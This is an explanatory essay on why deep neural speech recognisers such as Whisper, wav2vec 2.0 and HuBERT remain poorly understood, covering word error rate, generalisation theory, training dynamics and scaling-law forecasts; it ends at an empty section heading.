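# Why deep-learning systems remain poorly understood: the case of speech recognition

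## How does a speech recogniser work, and what would it mean to understand one?

A speech recogniser converts recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Recognisers caption videos, turn dictation into messages, and provide the input for voice assistants and medical note-taking software. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by running the network on many examples and adjusting them slightly each time. The finished network transcribes clear speech with few errors. Anyone who has the network's file can read every number in it, but nobody can fully explain why the training procedure works so well or what the network does with a sound.

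### Recognisers built from parts

The earliest speech-recognising machine was easy to understand. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog of the 1920s. Sound energy at about 500 hertz released a spring, which moved the dog. The vowel in "Rex" has a strong resonance near 500 hertz, so calling the dog's name usually worked. This explanation of the device is complete, and we can also use it to predict the device's mistakes, because any other sound with enough energy at 500 hertz would release the dog too.

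For decades after computers took over the task, engineers assembled recognisers from three main parts. A sound model scored how well each short slice of a recording matched each phoneme, a phoneme being a speech sound that distinguishes words, such as the first sound of "rice" against that of "lice". A pronunciation dictionary listed the phonemes in each word. A language model, estimated from written text, gave the probability of any sequence of words. The recogniser then searched for the words W that made this product largest:

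P(X | W) × P(W)

Here X is the recorded sound. The sound model and the dictionary gave P(X | W), the probability of the sound given the words, and the language model gave P(W), the probability of the words. Engineers trained the models separately and curated the dictionary by hand. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) lists both as drawbacks of the design.

The separation helped engineers explain errors. If a recogniser wrote "a spring" where the speaker had said "aspirin", an engineer could look up the dictionary entry for "aspirin", compare the probabilities the language model gave each phrase, and then check the sound model's scores. The sound model already consisted of many fitted statistics that nobody read individually, but it had a single, known function.

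Deep networks at first replaced only the sound model in this design. Yu, Seltzer and colleagues report in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this cut the word error rate (roughly the share of words a system gets wrong; the exact formula is below) from 23.6% to 17.0% on recordings of telephone conversations. Depth mattered a good deal, since a network with a single layer of about 16,000 units reached only 22.1%, while one with seven layers of about 2,000 units each reached 17.1%. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to features, the properties of the input that a network represents internally. People had designed the features of comparable older classifiers by hand, but the deep network formed its own from the data, so nobody had a list of them.

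The next step was the "end-to-end" recogniser, a single network trained as a whole to go from sound to text. In its pure form it has no dictionary and no separate language model. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) compares the two designs on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. The best end-to-end systems had reached a word error rate of 1.8% on LibriSpeech's cleaner recordings, against about 2.3% for the best systems that kept the older structure. The drawbacks the paper lists include the loss of separate modules, which might have helped people explain what a system does.

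### One sentence through Whisper

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an end-to-end recogniser. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "take no aspirin today". The recording contains 16,000 air-pressure measurements per second, or 32,000 numbers. Software converts these into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. It takes a window 25 milliseconds wide, computes the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, moves the window along by 10 milliseconds and repeats. The sentence becomes about 200 frames of 80 numbers each. Whisper processes audio in 30-second stretches, so the software pads the recording with silence to make 3,000 frames in all.

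The frames go into the encoder, the part of the network that processes the sound. Its first stage halves the number of time positions to 1,500, and the rest of the calculation happens in a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers at every position, multiplies them by parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), adds up the results and passes them through a fixed curve. It also mixes in numbers from other positions, so the result for the vowel of "no" can depend on the sound of "aspirin". The largest Whisper model has 32 layers in its encoder, and each layer outputs 1,280 numbers per position, or nearly two million numbers per layer. These outputs, called activations, differ for every recording, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

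The decoder then writes the text one piece at a time, a piece being a word or a fragment of a word. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the whole process into two lines:

h = E(A)

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

A is the spectrogram, E is the encoder and h is the encoder's final activations. The y's are pieces of text, and c is a few control markers that specify settings such as the language and whether to transcribe or translate. After "take", the decoder computes a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next pieces. In the simplest procedure, software picks the most likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again.

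Much of the difficulty is already present in the second line. Each new piece of text depends on both the sound and the text so far, so Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. A single network replaces the separate sound and language models of older recognisers. An engineer therefore has no separate pair of scores to help determine whether "no" came from the recording or from patterns in written English.

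### How training sets the numbers

A network starts with random parameters and produces nonsense. Training it requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For a recogniser like Whisper, the loss on one piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the correct piece. If the correct next piece is "no", the loss is 2.3 when the decoder gives it a probability of 0.1 and 0.1 when the probability is 0.9.

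Gradient descent reduces this number step by step. For every parameter at once, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter rose very slightly. It then moves each parameter a small distance in whichever direction lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step. Radford and colleagues used a refined version of this rule and repeated the step about a million times, each time on 256 thirty-second segments of sound. People choose the layout of the network, the data, the loss and the settings of the procedure, and the repeated steps set the values of the parameters.

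Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. Of these, 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English. The original models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters.

Transcripts are scarce for most of the world's languages, and two other models that researchers often study, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, do most of their learning without any. Both are self-supervised speech models, trained to predict hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hid about half of each recording, in stretches averaging 0.3 seconds. At each hidden moment, the network had to identify the true sound among 100 decoys from elsewhere in the same recording. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) replaced the decoys with labels. A simple clustering program sorted short frames of sound into 100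 groups by acoustic similarity, and the network learned to predict the group of each hidden frame. The team then sorted the trained network's activations into 500 groups and trained again on these better labels. No person named the groups or checked them against phonemes. Hsu and colleagues argue that consistent labels matter more here than correct ones.

Neither model writes text until researchers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of transcribed speech. It then outputs a letter or a blank about every 20 milliseconds. In the simplest case, software merges adjacent repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "s, blank, e, e, blank, e" becomes "see". Baevski and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 on about 53,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks and then on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, made up of 48 short recordings. With a separate language model to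 help choose the words, it reached a word error rate of 4.8% on clean read speech. Ten minutes of speech can contain only a small part of English vocabulary, so most of what the network represents about the sounds of English must come from the untranscribed recordings.

### Word error rate

Researchers measure recognisers by word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the output with a correct transcript, using as few edits as possible, and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words actually spoken,

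WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a recogniser turns "take no aspirin today" into "take aspirin today", it has deleted one of the four words, so the word error rate (WER) is 25%. The patient now has the opposite instruction. If the recogniser wrote "take no aspirin um today" instead, the one inserted word would also give a WER of 25%, but the mistake would be harmless.

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters in practice. Two clinicians compared 298 things that patients had said with what commercial recognisers wrote, and judged whether someone reading only the transcript would have misunderstood the patient's condition. WER separated the harmless errors from the serious ones only weakly. Measures that use neural networks to compare meanings did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The sample was small, excluded perfect transcripts and deliberately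 included some very poor ones, so it can't be used to estimate how often recognisers endanger patients. The results do suggest that WER can overstate or understate how serious errors are. The average WER in the sample was about 50%, yet the clinicians found no clinical effect in most cases.

Formatting also distorts WER. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and punctuation before counting errors cut Whisper's WER by up to half on several test sets, without changing what the network had recognised. Other researchers have proposed measures closer to meaning. *Beyond WER* (2026), for example, separately counts the medical conversations in which a transcript reverses a negation, as when "no fever" becomes "fever". Ellis and colleagues had a large language model grade the errors, and it matched the clinicians' agreed verdict in 90% of 50 test cases, but this method uses another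 deep network in place of a formula that anyone can check. Most comparisons between networks still use WER.

### Three senses of understanding

These networks are hard to understand mainly because of their scale and complexity, even when their parameters are public. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a well-known list of three sources of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy applies to many commercial recognisers, but hardly to Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI has not published Whisper's training recordings, but the other two models learned from public audiobooks. Technical illiteracy doesn't explain the difficulty either, since the people who built the networks are as puzzled as everyone else. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also names complexity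 as the central obstacle. Reading out the parameters of the largest Whisper model at one per second would take 49 years. A full printout of the arithmetic behind the word "no" would explain the output correctly but wouldn't help anyone understand it.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that an explanation has to be compact before a person can use it. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for the board game Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with human-like abilities also lack a compact explanation, because most of what they contain comes from a world full of detail. Speech has this kind of detail, including irregular spellings, accents and tens of thousands of words. By contrast, the code that trains a network is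 short and well understood. Their argument is a reason to expect that understanding a speech recogniser will be difficult, but they leave open whether someone will find a useful shorter description.

"Understanding" a recogniser can mean at least three different things, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others.

**Explaining why training yields a network that works.** Theories of generalisation are meant to explain why training, which starts from random parameters and reduces the error in small steps, produces a network that copes with new speakers. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this kind of ignorance learning opacity and trace it to three properties of training. Small differences in the starting values can grow into large ones, each step changes the parameters from which the computer calculates the next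 step, and the course of training depends on the particular data. Since removing these properties would change how networks learn, they conclude that some of the opacity may be permanent. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, though they concede that engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Simon and colleagues want laws for coarse quantities such as the average error, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Such laws could exist even if nobody ever explains the path of each parameter.

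**Describing what the trained network computes.** This sense concerns one trained network and one recording. A good description would be far shorter than the arithmetic and would identify which properties of the sound the layers represent and which of those led the decoder to write "no". Researchers test for such properties with small classifiers called probes. If the description is correct, removing the supposed cause while the network runs should change the word.

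**Predicting when the network will fail.** This can be done without examining the network's inner workings. In early versions of Whisper, Radford and colleagues noticed that transcripts often included a plausible but wrong name for the speaker. They found the cause without tracing any activations: many transcripts in the training data label the person talking. A short round of further training on transcripts without such labels fixed the problem. But they saw the fault before they explained it, which is the usual order. Yu and colleagues trained a network only on recordings that contained the full range of frequencies, and measured a WER of 27.5% on similar recordings. On the same speech without the frequencies above 4,000 hertz, roughly what an ordinary telephone line carries, the WER was 53.5%. When they converted part of the training data to the narrower range, it fell to 29.3%. Nobody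 could have predicted the 53.5% from the 27.5%, and human intuition would not have helped much either, since people follow a telephone call without difficulty.

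## Why does a huge network work on speech it has never heard?

Almost every recording that a recogniser transcribes in use is new to it. The speaker, the sentence and the room differ from anything in the training data, but the network usually gets the words right, which researchers call generalisation. Gradient descent only directly reduces the loss on the training recordings. A network could in principle reach a very low loss by storing those recordings with their transcripts, and then output nonsense for any other sound. Large networks are big enough to do this, and theorists still disagree about why they usually generalise instead.

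### Networks that can memorise anything

The experiment that made the puzzle famous used pictures. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random class. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could reproduce them only by memorising. A network with 1,649,402 parameters reproduced all of them, but it classified only 9.78% of new pictures correctly, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, the same network again fitted every training picture and classified about 86% of new ones correctly. On a larger collection, a bigger network learned 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

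Networks can memorize arbitrary labels for sound too. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 10 million of Whisper's thirty-second inputs, at 240,000 numbers each, it would need about 20 million parameters, about half as many as the smallest Whisper model has. Whisper's own training was less extreme, because at 150 words a minute its 680,000 hours of audio would contain about six billion words, or four for each parameter of the largest original model. The success of wav2vec 2.0 is harder to explain, because it learned to spell from 48 short recordings and has far more parameters than there are letters in their transcripts.

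The classical explanation of generalisation, statistical learning theory, starts from everything a network could compute under any setting of its parameters. Theorists call this collection the model class. If the class is small compared with the amount of data, a good fit to the training examples is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the error on new examples must be close to the error on the training ones. One common measure of the size of a class, Rademacher complexity, is its ability to match coin tosses:

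complexity = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ … xₙ are the training inputs, each σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and h runs over the functions in the class, each of which outputs +1 or −1. The score ranges from near 0 for a class that can't match random tosses to 1 for a class that can match any sequence. The random-label experiment is almost the same test, and its results imply a score of about 1 for these networks. The resulting bound on the error rate is around 100%, which is too high to be useful.

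*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why considering only the part of the class that training reaches doesn't save the classical view. That part is also large, because training itself found the settings that fit the random labels. Techniques to discourage memorising, such as penalising large parameters, don't account for the difference either. With all of them switched off, accuracy on new pictures fell only from 89% to 86%. A plainer network with slightly more parameters also fitted every true training label, but got only about 52% of new pictures right.

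All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, a small model class is necessary for a guarantee that holds for any source of data. A network with a huge model class may still do well on speech, but explaining why requires something about speech or training beyond the size of the class.

### Overfitting that does no harm

As deep networks and several simpler kinds of model grow, their error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Statistics textbooks explain the first fall and the rise as a trade-off. A model with too few adjustable numbers underfits, meaning that it misses real patterns. One with too many overfits, meaning that it also fits accidents of the training data, such as a cough or a mistyped transcript, and does worse on new data. The second fall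 begins past the size at which the model can just fit the training data perfectly, where the textbook account would have the error keep rising.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the effect with a linear model whose inputs are noisy copies of the number it has to predict. For example, suppose an engineer wants to estimate how loudly someone is speaking from a row of cheap microphones, each with its own hiss, and fits one weight per microphone to 100 recordings.

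- With five microphones, the fit more or less averages the readings, which works tolerably well.
- With 100 microphones, exactly one set of weights reproduces all 100 training values. It usually includes large positive and negative weights that happen to make the hiss come out right, and these ruin the estimate for the next recording.
- With 10,000 microphones, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero arrives at the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads small weights over thousands of microphones, so most of the hiss cancels.

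Wilson traces descriptions of double descent back to 1989, long before deep networks became popular.

Fitting faulty data perfectly can also do surprisingly little damage. Suppose 5% of the labels in a training set are wrong. A network that reproduces them all has a training error of zero, but its error on equally faulty new data can't fall below 5%. Adding data never closes this gap, so theories that rely on the gap shrinking can't explain good performance here. Such networks often still perform well, which researchers call benign overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, their networks fitted every one, and the error on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels rather than jumping. Theorists can calculate what happens in some linear models. As Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise it, the fitted function splits into a smooth part that makes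 the predictions and narrow spikes that pass through the faulty points and hardly affect anything else.

### A soft preference for simple solutions

For Wilson, these effects need no new theory, because any model will show them if it is flexible enough to fit anything and has a soft preference for simple solutions. His running example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power. Training minimises

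misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²  (with γ greater than 1)

so each higher power costs more than the last. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest good fit is the line. If they are pure noise, the fit pays for the high powers and passes through every point. The same model can therefore memorise noise and generalise from structured data, as the picture network did. In Wilson's tests, a polynomial with 15 powers and this penalty matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial at every size of training set.

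Nobody writes such a penalty into a deep network. Wilson argues that large networks nonetheless favour functions with short descriptions, and uses an old theorem, the countable hypothesis bound, to connect short descriptions with generalisation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

R(h) is the average error of the function h on new examples, R̂(h) is its average error on the n training examples, and Δ is the difference between the smallest and largest possible errors on one example. P(h) is the weight someone assigns to h before seeing the data, and the weights of all the functions add up to at most 1.

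The proof starts with a single function h chosen in advance. The probability that its training error understates its true error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). Setting this bound equal to δP(h), the function's share of the total allowed failure probability δ, and solving for t gives the square root above. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for all the functions at once, including whichever one training produces.

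To apply the bound to a network, choose a scheme for compressing networks into files, and give a network that compresses to C bits a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.693 × C. Suppose a recogniser trains on 10 million independent clips, and count a clip as an error if its transcript contains any mistake. (WER itself won't do, because insertions can push it above 100% without limit.) Each clip scores 0 or 1, so Δ = 1. A recogniser with 1.5 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 24 billion bits, and the slack, the amount the bound adds to the training error, is

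√(0.693 × 24,000,000,000 / 20,000,000) ≈ 29

For 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is only about 3, too small to matter. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a slack of 29 tells us nothing. Compression changes this:

| Size of the compressed network | Slack |
|---|---|
| 3 gigabytes (no compression) | about 29 |
| 3.6 megabytes | about 1 |
| 1 megabyte | about 0.53 |
| 100 kilobytes | about 0.17 |

If the 100-kilobyte version still got only 5% of the training clips wrong, it would get at most about 22% of new clips wrong.

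The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses well. A network that has memorised random labels can't get a useful one. Nobody can reliably store random yes-or-no labels for n clips in fewer than about n bits, so a network that reproduces them can't compress much below that. Its slack is then at least √(0.693/2), or about 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error of guessing. The bound can be informative for networks trained on real data. Wilson cites a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters makes at most 16.6% errors on CIFAR-10, and says that researchers have adapted the method to language models with billions of parameters.

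The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The clips must be independent, so a thousand clips from one podcast count as far fewer. New clips must come from the same source as the training clips. If compression changes the network's output, the training error must be measured on the compressed network. And the engineer must fix the compression scheme before seeing the data, since otherwise they could invent one that encodes the finished network as "1". Recognisers may also be hard to shrink this far. The spellings of 50,000 English words take up roughly 400 kilobytes as plain text, and a recogniser also has to represent how the words sound.

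A larger gap is that the bound applies to a finished network and doesn't explain why training finds one that compresses. Wilson reports that bigger networks often compress into smaller files after training, and calls the reason an open question. One suggestion is that as networks grow, a larger share of the parameter settings that fit the data are "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss. Those parameters can be stored with fewer digits. If flat settings vastly outnumber the others, almost any search method should find one, and Wilson concludes that the particular bias of gradient descent isn't necessary for reasonable generalisation.

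Researchers have tested this with "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a set happens to fit the training data. In some experiments it generalised about as well as gradient descent, and in others it did worse. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that both can happen in matrix factorisation, a simplified relative of a neural network. Guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the training data, but it improves towards perfect generalisation as more layers are added. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. Even in this simple setting, whether the preference comes from the network's layout or from the training procedure depends on the network's width and depth.

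Sterkenburg and colleagues object to calling any of this an explanation by simplicity. The length of a description depends on the code, and a code that makes one function's description short can make another's long. The bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. An engineer who fixes a scheme, compresses a network and measures its training error can still rely on the resulting guarantee. But the objection weakens the bound as an explanation, because nobody has derived from the nature of speech that a good recogniser should have a short description.

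### A mechanics of learning

If what we lack is an explanation of how training selects a solution, a theory of training should provide it. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of moving bodies, and point to five kinds of progress.

Theorists can calculate the whole course of training exactly for some simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Other results come from limits, especially the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the scale of the starting parameters determines whether training is "lazy", so that the activations for a given input hardly change, or "rich", so that they reorganise around the structure of the data. Researchers have also found empirical laws for coarse quantities, including scaling laws that relate error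 to network size and the amount of data. Theories of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose, already have practical uses. With the right scaling, the best step size stays nearly the same as a network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small network with less compute. Networks with different layouts often reach similar performance and similar activations, which suggests that a common explanation exists.

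One of the empirical laws, the edge of stability, shows what success looks like. Call the steepest curvature of the loss its sharpness, s. Near the bottom of a valley, at a distance x along the sharpest direction, the loss is about ½sx² and its slope is sx. A step of gradient descent with step size η therefore moves the network from x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If η is 0.02 and s is 90, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so the network overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it every time. If s is 110, the factor is −1.2 and the overshoots grow. The boundary between shrinking and growing overshoots is s = 2/η, which is 100 here.

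In experiments with three kinds of network and various step sizes, the sharpness rose during training until it reached 2/η, and then stayed close to it. Theorists can explain why it stays there. The valley isn't perfectly bowl-shaped, so the growing overshoots push the parameters towards flatter ground, which lowers the sharpness again. Equations based on this account closely match the parameters' path. Theorists haven't explained why the sharpness rises in realistic networks, or why flatter ground sometimes goes with better generalisation. The law describes training that uses all the data at every step. The theory is less complete for training like Whisper's, which used 256 segments at a time and a more elaborate update rule.

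Simon and colleagues concede that "our understanding remains primitive". Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are cheap, and that other sciences also took decades. The solvable cases look nothing like a large language model, but partial theories can still be useful, as with step sizes. Other critics doubt that equations about parameters will ever explain high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics, and expect something like a biology and a psychology of networks to work alongside it. They also consider whether AI will solve the problem before people do. They answer that theory is already useful and that human oversight will need a theory people can follow. They also predict that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, though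 this forecast could soon be out of date.

Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead. They largely agree, saying that it needs both. The edge of stability appears in networks that classify pictures, and no term in the equation above represents what a network is learning, so a theory of why recognisers cope with new voices would also have to describe how voices vary.

### What depth does to a small change in the sound

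Yu and colleagues offered an explanation specific to speech in 2013. They asked what happens to a small change in the input, such as a slight difference in pronunciation, as it passes through the layers. If the change entering a layer is δ, the change leaving it is approximately

δ(next) ≈ D Wᵀ δ

where W holds the layer's parameters and D holds the slopes of the curve that the layer applies. Their network used an S-shaped curve that keeps every output v between 0 and 1. Its slope is v(1 − v), which never exceeds 0.25 and is close to zero for the many outputs near 0 or 1. Most of the parameters were small too. On average, each layer therefore shrank the change. The largest factors they measured were above 1, so some changes grew, as they must if "rice" and "lice" are to end up far apart.

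This fits the advantage that deep networks had over shallow ones on telephone conversations. It also fits how little a deep network gained from correcting for differences between speakers. Older recognisers often rescaled the frequencies in a recording to compensate for the length of the speaker's vocal tract. The rescaling reduced errors by 9% in an older type of sound model and by 7% in a one-layer network, but by only 2% in a seven-layer network. The deep network had apparently already learned to discount much of this difference between speakers.

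The shrinking applies only to changes that are small compared with the variety in the training data. The network trained without telephone-quality sound, for example, got about half the words wrong on it. Similarly, a seven-layer network trained on a mixture of clean and noisy recordings had an average WER of 13.4%, equal to the best earlier system, which adapted itself to each speaker and environment. When Yu and colleagues trained it on clean speech alone, the average rose to 30.6%. The layers learn from the training data which differences are irrelevant and suppress them. Adding telephone-quality speech to the training data cut the average distance between the last hidden layer's activations for the full-range and telephone-quality versions of a sound from 5.27 to 3.12.

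The mathematical part of this account doesn't carry over directly to Whisper. Whisper's layers use a curve whose slope can reach 1, and they add their input back to their output, so a small change doesn't have to shrink. According to a more general theory of the same kind, the information bottleneck, networks go through a training phase in which they discard whatever the task doesn't need. Communications of the ACM reported that an independent team didn't consistently find this phase, and that networks without it still generalised.

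### Where the accounts stop

The noise experiment is useful for comparing these accounts because the two networks had the same layout and differed only in their training recordings. A bound based on the model class is equally uninformative for both. The countable hypothesis bound could give each network a guarantee for new clips like those it trained on, but it gives the clean-speech network none for speech on a noisy street. Learning mechanics might one day describe how the loss and the sharpness developed in each network, but it can't yet be used to calculate from the recordings which noises a network will tolerate. Yu and colleagues do address the difference between the networks, with the rule that training must include representative examples, but they have no measure of how representative those examples must be.

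*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) reports similar limits across the field. A theorem about the lazy regime may explain why training reaches a low loss without explaining how features form, and a bound may be correct but too loose to use.

The largest omission is feature learning, which Wilson himself names as one of the things that set deep networks apart. Many older models compute w · φ(x) and learn only the weights w. A deep network also learns the features φ, which determine which inputs it treats as alike. Deciding which sounds are alike is most of the problem in speech recognition. A child and an adult saying "rice" produce very different spectrograms, while one person's "rice" and "lice" can look much the same, so a recogniser has to treat the first pair as similar and the second as different. Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why neural networks learn such similarities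 so efficiently.

The bounds can't fill this gap, because they depend only on training error and compressed size. Two recognisers could have the same training error and compressed size, and therefore the same guarantee, even if one identified "rice" from its opening consonant and the other from the words before it. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among their open problems. They also list the question of whether separately trained networks learn similar representations, since the answer depends on how similarity is measured. For now, researchers who want to know which clue a recogniser uses have to study that particular network. They can change its input, for instance by cutting the words before "rice", or examine its activations.

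## Can accuracy be predicted before a recogniser is trained?

Theorists can't yet calculate a recogniser's accuracy from its design and training data, but engineers can often estimate it by extrapolating from smaller networks. They train several, plot error against size, and extend the curve to the intended size. The curve tends to follow a simple scaling law.

### The formula, term by term

For the loss, the usual scaling law is a power law plus a constant:

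L(x) = L∞ + βx^α

Here x is the resource the engineer varies, such as the number of parameters, the hours of training data or the amount of computation. The exponent α is negative and determines how quickly the loss falls, while β sets the height of the curve. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became. Some of the floor comes from speech itself, since a mumbled word may fit two transcripts equally well. The rest comes from whatever stays fixed while x grows, such as the set of recordings when only the network is enlarged.

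Without a floor, each doubling of x multiplies the loss by 2^α. If α = −0.2, that factor is about 0.87, so each doubling cuts the loss by 13%, and halving the loss takes five doublings, or 32 times as much of the resource. On logarithmic axes, this law is a straight line. A floor makes the line level off.

Engineers care more about WER than about loss. In 2023 Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues at Amazon studied a network that re-ranks a recogniser's candidate transcripts. They found that WER also followed a power law as the network and its training data grew, over more than two orders of magnitude. Later speech researchers adopted the formula

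WER(x) = βx^α

which has no floor. Taken literally, it means that a big enough network would make almost no errors. That can't be quite right, because the reference transcripts contain mistakes too, but the formula may still work over a limited range.

### Thirteen recognisers

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, tested the formula on 13 recognisers they modelled on Whisper. The models have from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters and learned from up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. Seven learned from the same 180,000 hours and differ only in size. Five more have 1 billion parameters each and learned from different amounts of data, from 11,250 to 360,000 hours. The last has 18 billion parameters and learned from 360,000 hours. The team used the same training settings for all 13 because they wanted a controlled comparison more than the best possible accuracy.

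Each law was judged by its R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. On FLEURS, a test set covering 102 languages, model size predicted WER well within a single language, with an R² of about 0.95.

The amount of training data in a language predicted its WER much less well, with an R² of about 0.5. Polish and Portuguese had 300 hours each in the 180,000-hour collection, yet the 9-billion-parameter model had a WER of 27.7% on Polish and 14.1% on Portuguese. To explain such differences, Chen and colleagues point to how closely the training recordings resemble the test recordings and how closely spelling matches pronunciation. Spanish and Italian, which are spelled much as they sound, often reached low error rates with less data than English or French needed.

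The team also tracked the average WER for English, Spanish and Turkish during training. For a given model size, the amount of computation used so far predicted WER with an R² of about 0.82. Engineers can therefore estimate the final WER from early checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), which could help them abandon a bad run early.

### Where extrapolation goes wrong

A high R² means that a formula fits points the researchers already have. Forecasting a larger model is a harder test, and the study's own numbers show why. Averaged over six English test sets, WER fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% at 9 billion. If a power law without a floor passes through both points, its exponent is

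α = ln(6.3 / 12.1) / ln(9 / 0.25) ≈ −0.18

This law predicts that WER will fall by 24% between 2 and 9 billion parameters, since (9/2)^−0.18 ≈ 0.76. Chen and colleagues report a fall of 11.3%. For that to be true, the 2-billion-parameter model must have had a WER of about 7.1%, whereas the law gives 8.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came before 2 billion parameters, with an exponent of about −0.26 up to that size and about −0.08 after it.

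The calculation couldn't have revealed this, because some curve of the form βx^α passes exactly through any two points. If we add the 2-billion-parameter model as a third point, we can also solve for a floor, and we get a floor of about 6% and an exponent of about −0.8. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the law predicts a WER of 4.1% without a floor and 6.0% with one. A formula with three adjustable numbers can also fit these three points exactly, so 6% isn't a reliable estimate of the true floor, but the example shows how much a forecast can depend on including one. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

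A floor in this fit could come from the training data or settings rather than from a limit of speech itself. All the models learned from the same 180,000 hours of audio, and a larger collection might lower the floor. They were also trained with identical settings, which may have affected the fit because a step size that suits a narrow network may be wrong for a wide one.

The FLEURS results allow a fairer test, because Chen and colleagues published the error rates at all seven sizes. Suppose an engineer had trained only the three smallest models, fitted a power law without a floor, and used it to predict the other four:

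| Parameters | English, measured (%) | English, predicted (%) | Georgian, measured (%) | Georgian, predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 9.5 | 7.2 | 87.4 | 96 |
| 4 billion | 8.5 | 5.5 | 74.2 | 86 |
| 9 billion | 8.5 | 4.0 | 54.2 | 76 |
| 18 billion | 7.7 | 3.0 | 45.1 | 69 |

The predicted error rate is far too low for English and far too high for Georgian. Setting a floor on the error rate would improve the English prediction but worsen the Georgian one, since Georgian improved faster as the models grew. English had 73,000 hours of training data and Georgian had 90. Perhaps the small models used most of their capacity on the common languages, though the error rates alone can't confirm this. With even less data, error rates can stop falling steadily as models grow. Afrikaans, with 5.5 hours, had an error rate of 96% at 1 billion parameters, 152% at 9 billion and 92% at 18 billion.

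Afrikaans was an exception. Across the 50 languages with the least data, each with under 35 hours, the average error rate fell from 59% to 45% when model size increased from 1 to 9 billion parameters. A transcript with a 45% error rate is still close to useless, but the improvement was larger than English speakers got from the same increase in size.

### What size can't replace

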